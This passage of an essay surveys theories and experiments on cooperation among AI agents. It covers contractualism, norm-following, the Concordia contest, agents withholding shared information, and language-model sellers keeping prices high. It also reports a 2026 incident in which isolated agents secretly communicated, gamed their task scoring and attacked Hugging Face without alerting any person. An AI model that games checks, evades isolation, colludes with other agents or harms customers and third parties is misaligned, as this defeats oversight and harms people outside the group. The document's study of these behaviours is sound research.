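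The guilty agents were easy to exploit, and they needed most of the group to share their guilt. This work predates language model agents, and its networks learned only from the rewards in the game. A language model has already learned from human writing that taking too much is unfair, but it may still do so.

### What everyone affected would agree to

Contractualism is the philosophical view that right and wrong depend on what people could agree to under fair conditions. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems should apply this standard when people's interests conflict. They imagine well-informed bargainers with unlimited time, each of whom will accept an agreement only if it leaves them better off than they would be without one. The bargainers may be entirely self-interested, but the AI agent carries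 out what they would agree to, even if it could gain more by doing something else.

One way to define the best agreement is by Nash's rule from the previous section, which picks the agreement with the largest product of everyone's gains. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose both players would defect without an agreement and get 1 point each. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, a gain of 1, so the product is 1. If they take turns at being the lone defector, each averages 1.5 points, a gain of 0.5, so the product is 0.25. Neither player would agree to be the lone cooperator every time. A contractualist agent should therefore cooperate, provided it can assume the other player would keep to the agreement too.

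Real negotiations take time, and an AI agent often cannot reach the people affected. Levine and colleagues propose three substitutes that take less effort. The agent can simulate the negotiation (which they call virtual bargaining), ask what would happen if everybody acted the same way, or follow a rule that summarises past agreements. It should pick the method with the best expected result after accounting for the effort each one takes.

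Knowing what a rule is for helps an agent decide when to set it aside. One of their examples is a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. If every neighbour has been invited to a New Year's Eve party and has agreed to the noise, the ban protects no one that night.

The formula for choosing between methods has a technical problem. Doubling the scale for one person's gains doubles the product for every agreement, so the best agreement stays the same. But the penalty for thinking does not double, so the agent may need to use a different method. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one option, and their experiment did not need it.

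They tested four models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini) on 240 stories in which an AI agent might break a rule. In one, a collaborator is out of reach and the agent must decide whether to open that person's protected file on a shared drive. In half the stories, breaking the rule would cause a little harm and benefit everyone involved. In the other half, it would cause more harm and benefit only the rule breaker.

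When told to follow simple rules, the models wrote little and were nearly always right in the second half, but often wrong in the first. When told to simulate a bargain, they were almost always right in both halves but wrote the most. A third prompt let them choose between the two methods, and its results fell in between. It seemed to help the smallest model, o4-mini, the most.

These scores don't show that contractualism gives good moral advice. Levine and colleagues defined the right answer as the one that would benefit everyone, and the bargaining prompt told the models to look for that answer. The stories also made the harms and benefits clear. A working agent would have to guess whether the owner of the file would consent, and it could easily guess whatever helped it finish its task.

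A simulated bargain may also depend on the order in which the model considers the parties. *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), from the Centre for Human Progress, describes a project led by Levine and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna. It cites tests of four leading models in which reordering the same considerations changed the models' moral judgments in up to 22% of cases.

The question "What if everybody did that?" is simpler and resembles the one behind Kantian equilibrium. Piatti and colleagues found that a reminder based on it helped communities in the GovSim fishery last longer and raised efficiency by 24%. When Curvo and colleagues repeated the test, the reminder made no difference to Llama-2 models or Qwen-2.5-7B.

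The question has the same limits as Kantian equilibrium. It works best when everyone has the same choices, as the five fishers do. An agent that relies on it alone will also keep limiting its catch while its neighbours take all the fish.

### What someone like me does here

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) starts from how people behave among strangers. It suggests that people decide mostly by completing patterns, as a language model continues a text. A person recognizes what kind of situation they are in and what kind of person they are, then does what such a person would do there. People usually do this automatically, as when they lower their voices in a library.

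Leibo and colleagues give the example of Alice, who is hungry and sees an apple and a banana. She likes apples, so she eats the apple. But if she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she eats the banana. An economist would say that Alice puts some value on Bob's wishes. Leibo and colleagues say only that the memory changes the context, which makes a different action the likely continuation.

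They call a behaviour normative if people across a large group conventionally approve of it or disapprove of the alternative. Approval can be a smile or some gossip, and disapproval can be as severe as prison. These sanctions influence bystanders as well as their target. For example, complaining to a friend about the prime minister's conduct does nothing to the prime minister, but it teaches the friend how people expect a prime minister to behave.

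They therefore propose that an AI agent should learn what is appropriate in each setting, rather than aim to match its user's goals. What is appropriate will differ between an assistant for a comedy writer and one for a customer service desk. Societies work even though their members want different things, they argue, because people share ways of preventing and settling conflicts.

### Rationality as a norm

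*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the theory, applies the same idea to rational choice. It treats listing one's options, predicting their consequences and picking the option with the highest value as a practice that people learn and that some communities enforce. An economist's paper may be rejected for ignoring this practice, and a manager may get into trouble for making a decision without a cost-benefit analysis.

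A language model can follow this practice without wanting anything. If the goal in its prompt is to maximise quarterly profits, it will continue with the kind of plan found in business writing, because that goal makes such a continuation more likely.

This would explain why models might treat a payoff table as a textbook exercise. Defecting may be the appropriate answer to an exercise, but it would tell us little about how the model would act as a colleague or a neighbour. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in nearly all of Cobben and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma stories, but not when given only the payoffs. Leibo and colleagues' theory can explain this difference as the model following the norms of each situation.

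But this explanation would have fit the opposite result just as well. If Claude had cooperated in the matrix, someone could have attributed that to a norm of kindness. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to find out what counts as appropriate before anyone sees the choices, for instance by having other people or models rate how appropriate both options are in each version of the game.

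The theory also has to explain why the reasoning model o1 usually gave the textbook answer in Li and Shirado's public goods game but not in their dictator game, even though both prompts were lists of points.

Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory is simpler than rational choice because it needs only pattern completion, while rational choice needs a maximiser and a utility function for each situation. But their pattern completer contains everything a person or model has absorbed from a culture. Fehr and Schmidt's formula has two numbers and makes predictions exact enough that some can be shown to be wrong, which is an advantage over a theory that is hard to contradict.

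Their stronger argument is that rational-choice theories usually take preferences as given, while people's tastes change with experience and company. Skilled behaviour also does not always depend on calculation. A study they cite found that expert bow makers among the Hadza of Tanzania, who make effective hunting bows, did not know some of the trade-offs in the design. Many justified their choices by saying that this was the Hadza way.

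### The Concordia contest

In late 2024, Leibo and several of his co-authors also helped run a contest for agents in situations where people would normally rely on such norms. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Concordia is a text simulation in which characters say what they want to do and a program called the Game Master decides what happens. Twenty-five teams submitted a final agent.

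Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams could compete only on the instructions, memory and reasoning steps they built around it. There were five kinds of story:

- friends choosing a pub when each has a favourite
- merchants haggling over fruit
- workers deciding whether to join a strike
- two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
- contestants on a reality show playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma

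In some runs, most characters used the submitted agent and a few used strategies written by the organisers, to test whether a cooperative group could stay cooperative. In the other runs, the submitted agent was in the minority and had to fit in with the majority's customs. The final tests used new variations of the stories, so the teams could not prepare for particular characters or settings.

The agents scored 0.426 on average, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best. Five did clearly better than a baseline that the organisers called the rational agent, but most did about as well or worse. Scores were 10 to 20 points lower, out of 100, in stories that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

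The five best agents and the baseline then played against each other. The winner, which had ranked fourth in the first stage, tried to find common ground with the other characters while still considering its own expected profit. The agent that had ranked first came last in the final by the contest's main rating, below the rational agent, though it did better under other scoring methods. So an agent that does well with the organisers' characters may do badly with other strong agents.

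Smith and colleagues found that agents lost track of their goals, made selfish choices, or said one thing and did another. They attribute many of these failures to the underlying model, which sometimes produced no relevant text. Several teams also reported much higher scores during development than in the final tests, so they may have tuned their agents too closely to the practice stories. Far stronger models are now available, and the 2024 scores are probably a poor guide to how they would perform.

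The contest can't settle which theory is right, because the agents differed in too many ways. It does show that learning human customs from text was not enough for a small model to use them well, even in stories designed to reward cooperation.

### The reply from game theory

A game theorist can accept most of this and put it into the utility function. Suppose breaking a norm of cooperation feels as bad to a player as losing 1.5 points. Defecting is then worth 1.5 against a cooperator and −0.5 against a defector. Cooperating is still worth 2 and 0, so it becomes the dominant action. If the norm permits defecting against defectors, the game becomes a stag hunt.

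A utility function can also include the question "What if everybody did that?" *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* uses a player that economists call *homo moralis*. It puts some weight on its own payoff and the remaining weight, κ, on what it would get if everyone acted as it does. In a prisoner's dilemma where the player loses 1 point by switching to cooperation, whatever the other player does, but would gain 1 point if both switched, it cooperates if κ is above one half.

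Leibo and colleagues object that the analyst has to supply these numbers from outside, and small changes in them can reverse the prediction. The arms race in the section on framing shows how much this matters. But their own theory has a similar gap, because someone has to specify which norm a given context will bring to mind.

Game theorists also ask how a norm survives agents that ignore it. Hughes and colleagues' guilty agents could be exploited, and so could Piche and colleagues' language models trained on the combined score. Punishment can protect a norm, but the Centre for Human Progress points out that the punisher usually has to give something up, so enforcement is a cooperation problem too. Among AI agents, the designers decide who makes that sacrifice. Punishment can also sustain a harmful norm just as well as a good one.

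Leibo and colleagues argue that pattern completion can account for the effects of incentives, with sanctions acting as information about what is expected. This is hard to reconcile with Piche and colleagues' training, in which language models that had already absorbed human norms learned to claim every coin. Even if the models picked up this habit by repetition, the points determined which moves the training repeated. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) similarly found that models in repeated dilemmas often failed to act morally when doing so lowered their payoff, even though the prompt made the moral issue explicit.

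When a repeated game has several equilibria, incentives alone don't determine which one the players expect, but a shared norm can. Game theory is then more useful for working out which norms could last than for predicting which one a group will have.

### Different predictions

Many results fit several of these views, so the useful tests are those where the views predict different behavior. One such test is to tell an agent in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma that its co-player will probably defect. A player who dislikes inequality should then defect too, while a *homo moralis* player with κ above one half should still cooperate.

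Contractualism and the usual models of social preferences can give different verdicts on price fixing. Two sellers who agree to charge high prices do equally well, so neither feels envy or guilt towards the other. A contractualist agent has to consider whether the customers would accept the agreement, and they would not. The other models can give the same result only if the analyst also counts the customers' payoffs.

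The theory of appropriateness predicts that an agent's role will affect its choice even if the payoffs, the partner and everyone's expectations stay the same. Ye and colleagues' persona experiments give this some support, since rewording a persona sharply changed how often GPT-5.2 cooperated. But the experiments did not hold the models' expectations fixed, and a model given a different persona may also expect different behaviour from its partner.

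A fourth test changes the payoffs and keeps everything else the same. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), six players with 40 units each contribute to a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool ends up below 120 units, everyone loses their savings with probability *p*. Each player's fair share is 20 units. If the others contribute theirs, a selfish player can do the same and keep 20 for certain, or contribute nothing and keep 40 with probability 1 − *p*, so contributing is better when *p* is above one half. An agent that contributes the same amount whatever the risk is following a habit, whether generous or selfish.

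If language models just continued human patterns, they should behave roughly like people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that they mostly do not. People usually cooperate between 20% and 50% of the time in prisoner's dilemma studies, but the tested models either cooperated far more often or not at all. Affonso found several models within that range, so the result depends on the models and the prompt.

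The same paper tested a simple program that contributes to a public good as long as others do. Its contributions fell from 48% to 7% of what it had, much like people's. All but one of the language models failed to reproduce this decline, despite being trained on vast amounts of human writing. Defenders of the theory of appropriateness could reply that developers train these models to act as assistants, and so they do what an assistant would do. If so, people's behaviour in the game is a poor guide to how the models will behave.

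## Agents in markets and on shared tasks

Agents at work pass on information, set prices and share what they discover, often in ways that affect people outside the game. Payoffs alone have predicted their behaviour poorly in these settings. Some agents have refused to help when they had nothing to lose by helping, while others have helped each other without being asked, even though it left them worse off.

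### Help that costs nothing

Someone who sends a colleague a document usually loses nothing, so sending it is not a social dilemma. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested whether language models would share information under similar conditions. Ten agents, all copies of one model, worked together for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory listed who held each piece. Agents could request and send as many pieces as they liked, and kept a copy of everything they sent. Completing a task earned the agent $10,000. Every agent was instructed to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

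Sending a piece doesn't change the sender's revenue, so a selfish agent has no direct reason to send it or to withhold it. An agent that follows the instructions should always send it.

A simple program completed 204 tasks by requesting everything it needed, answering every request and submitting every finished task. The table shows each model's result as a percentage of that total. To separate ability from willingness, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. With automatic requests, a low score suggests that the agents did not send what others asked for. With automatic answers, it suggests that they were bad at asking for information or submitting tasks. In the last column, agents earned a $1,000 bonus for each piece of information they sent.

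| Model | No automation | Automatic requests | Automatic answers | Bonus for sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 62% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | 33% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 7% |

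o3 is the clearest case of withholding. It reached 95% when a program answered its requests, so it could do the work, but only 15% when its copies had to answer. In 39% of its private notes, it wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage. One agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote this way.

Bargaining can make sense when others will only share information in exchange for something. Each o3 agent was working with nine copies of itself, so if they all expected to have to trade for information, they would have been right.

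Yadav and colleagues also conclude that o3-mini and GPT-5-mini were unwilling to help, but the evidence for o3-mini is weaker. When copies of o3-mini wrote the requests, it answered about 95% of them and completed half of the possible tasks. Its score fell to 17% only when a program sent the requests automatically, asking every holder for every missing piece in every round. The number of messages may have contributed to the drop.

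With the bonus, even a selfish agent does better by sending what others request. The bonus nearly tripled o3's score, but o3 still completed less than half of the possible tasks. Telling the agents exactly what to do (request what you need, send what others request, submit when ready) raised GPT-5-mini's score to 77%, more than the bonus did. GPT-5-mini may have needed a clearer idea of how to cooperate as much as a reason to do it.

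More capable models were not less cooperative overall, although the paper's title suggests they were. Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between general capability and performance across eight models from 2025. The results do show that instructing agents to serve the group is not always enough to make them cooperate. Huang and colleagues' models nearly always reached the best outcome when given that goal, but they were playing games with explicit payoffs. In Yadav and colleagues' study, the agents had to recognise that answering a request would raise the total.

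### How sellers can keep prices high

Economists often study cooperation between sellers in a simulated market where two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. The Nash equilibrium price in a single period is about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. The table shows each firm's profit at these two prices, calculated from the market's demand formula, with the row firm's profit first.

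| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 1.92** | 33.8, 33.8 | 11.8, 36.8 |
| **Charge 1.47** | 36.8, 11.8 | 22.3, 22.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, but firms usually play it repeatedly, so the threat of punishment can keep prices high. Suppose that once a firm undercuts its rival, it faces a price of 1.47 from then on. Its most profitable cut is to about 1.66, which earns it 41 once, but then it earns 22.3 per period instead of 33.8. Keeping the high price is better if the firm values profit in the next period at least 40% as much as profit now.

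In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed that Q-learning agents can learn to keep prices high by trial and error. Without being told to, the agents learned strategies that resembled rewards and punishments. If one agent cut its price, the other charged less for several periods, and this punishment gradually faded. But the agents needed long training, and later studies found that the result depended on how much the agents explored and how similar they were.

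### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need that training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in this market for 300 periods. The agents saw both firms' past prices and their own sales and profits, and could write notes for themselves. They could communicate only through prices, and did not know their competitor was a program. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit.

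The researchers gave the agents one of two prompts. The first included a warning against actions that "undermine profitability", and the second included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Prices rose above the competitive level with both. They averaged 1.69 with the second prompt, and each firm earned 28.6. With the first, prices were higher still, and profits were close to those of a monopoly. When the researchers asked, agents with the first prompt also said that a lower price would increase sales, so a lack of this knowledge does not explain their higher prices.

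Fish and colleagues think fear of a price war is part of the explanation. When they returned to earlier points in the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent's next price rose by an average of 0.04. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. So the written plans influence prices, but by much less than the 0.22 difference between 1.69 and the competitive price.

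The agents also punished price cuts, but only mildly. With the first prompt, an agent lowered its next price by an average of about 0.10 for every 1.00 its rival had cut, and the reduction partly carried over into later periods. At that rate, if a firm permanently cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66, its rival would drop only to about 1.87. The firm that cut first would earn about 39 per period instead of 34, so the punishment would not deter a seller that could work this out. But a large cut might provoke a stronger response than the average suggests.

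In another test, the agents' prompts included the statement that earlier profits were better than later ones, which should make undercutting more tempting. The average price barely fell, from 1.689 to 1.685. The high prices therefore seem to come at least partly from agents missing chances to undercut, not just from a threat that makes undercutting unprofitable. When agents with the two prompts competed, the one whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more.

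The problem persists with more capable models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first prompt and a high level of reasoning. The average price was 1.79 and each firm earned 27.2, both about 22% above the competitive level.

The size of the effect varies by model. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) used the same prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1. Average prices were above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first prompt and 29% with the second.

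Whether language models keep prices high also depends on the software around them. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market with identical products where everyone buys from the cheaper seller. A payoff table predicts prices barely above cost, and most of the ordinary learning programs ended up there. Language models kept prices high when they set a price every period and could see the full record of their rival's prices. They moved towards the competitive price when they instead read summaries of their own profits and updated a distribution of prices every 25 or 50 periods. In some markets with agents of different designs, one agent kept its price high and the other learned to stay just below it, so both charged more than cost.

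Regulators therefore can't rely on checking the prompt and the model, and sellers can't rely on asking the model. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, the answer was no.

### What high prices cost customers

In the market that Fish and colleagues used, raising prices from the competitive to the monopoly level increases the two firms' combined profit by about 23 per period. Their customers lose about 39, by economists' usual measure of consumer benefit. Part of that loss goes to the sellers as profit, and the rest benefits nobody, because about 21 of every 100 potential customers no longer buy anything. The sellers' cooperation is therefore efficient only if the customers' losses are ignored.

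The same can happen to someone selling at auction. Fish and colleagues had two agents repeatedly bid for an item that both valued equally. When the prompt emphasised that higher bids win more often, the agents bid close to the full value. When it emphasised that lower bids bring higher profits, they often bid well below that, and each earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value at the auctioneer's expense.

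Garra compared three ways for a regulator to bring prices down. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not always to the competitive level. Deducting the damages a firm could expect to pay for overcharging brought prices close to that level, even with the first prompt. Adding a third seller that chose its prices at random had the largest effect. These results come from one model, but they suggest that changing the sellers' incentives or adding competition works better than warning them.

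### Agents that organised themselves

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents separate cybersecurity tasks, some of which had mistakenly been made impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Over the next five days, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to get a passing score without solving the tasks. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly hoping to learn how OpenAI scored the tasks. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

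The agents' situation was similar to a public goods game. A general way to cheat would have helped every agent that had an impossible task, including those that had done nothing to find it. A selfish agent would therefore leave the work to others, but METR did not notice any free-riding. Most agents shared what they found without asking for anything in return, and many accepted assignments from other agents.

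Some agents also ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of success, to gain information for the others. Agents that organised these experiments looked for volunteers with little time left and sometimes pressured them. One agent with plenty of time left hesitated because it would give up its own chance. It agreed after others urged it to, reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

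Some of the volunteers likewise believed they had already ruined their chance of passing. An agent that expects to fail loses little by helping, so some of these sacrifices were close to the help that o3 withheld, which it could have given at no loss to itself. Agents with more to lose did not always volunteer. One abandoned a planned experiment because it thought the others would learn too little to justify the risk to its own task.

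### Explaining the teamwork

A shared goal explains part of this behaviour. METR analysed 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour for joining. Of these, 97 wanted access to the scoring system or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and only 21 mentioned helping the others or the group. For most, joining served their own interests as well as the group's. But a shared goal doesn't explain why so few left the work to others, or why some ran experiments whose results would arrive only after their own run had ended.

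Training may explain more of the agents' collaboration. A researcher told METR that the agents had learned during training to collaborate in some cases, though METR did not investigate this. If training rewarded agents for the group's success, then a payoff table that counts only an agent's own task leaves out what training reinforced. Agents that Piche and colleagues trained with summed rewards were similarly willing to give up points for a partner.

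In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), Tel Aviv University sociologist Or Rubin also considers group rewards a possible explanation. He offers two others. One is that models learn to be agreeable, so they may give in when other agents keep urging them. The other is that they imitate the human writing they learn from, which is full of solidarity and self-sacrifice. Agreeableness fits the cases in which agents hesitated and then gave in, but much of the sharing happened without such urging. Imitation fits the way the agents wrote about their "peers" and the "collective". But human writing is also full of haggling, which o3 seemed to imitate, so imitation alone doesn't explain why a model follows one pattern and not the other.

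About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. This similarity may also have helped them understand each other's cryptic messages, and it can itself be a reason to cooperate. But similarity is not enough to ensure cooperation, since the o3 agents were all copies of one model too and they withheld information from each other.

Training for teamwork, combined with a shared goal, seems the most likely explanation, but nobody has tested it. One way to do so would be to compare versions of a model with and without such training on tasks they can solve, so that helping others requires a sacrifice.

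METR's researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and they warn that the model may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The records also cover only agents that found the others, so they don't show how many of the rest would have joined in.

### Cooperation with whom

The agents that readily helped each other did little for anyone outside the group. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but METR's search found at most six that considered alerting a person to what other agents were doing, and none did. One agent judged the attack to be malicious and refused to take part. By the group's standards it was defecting, but it did what Hugging Face and OpenAI would have wanted. Similarly, a seller that undercuts its rival defects against the rival but saves its customers money. Calling an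 agent "cooperative" therefore means little without saying whom it cooperates with and whom that harms.
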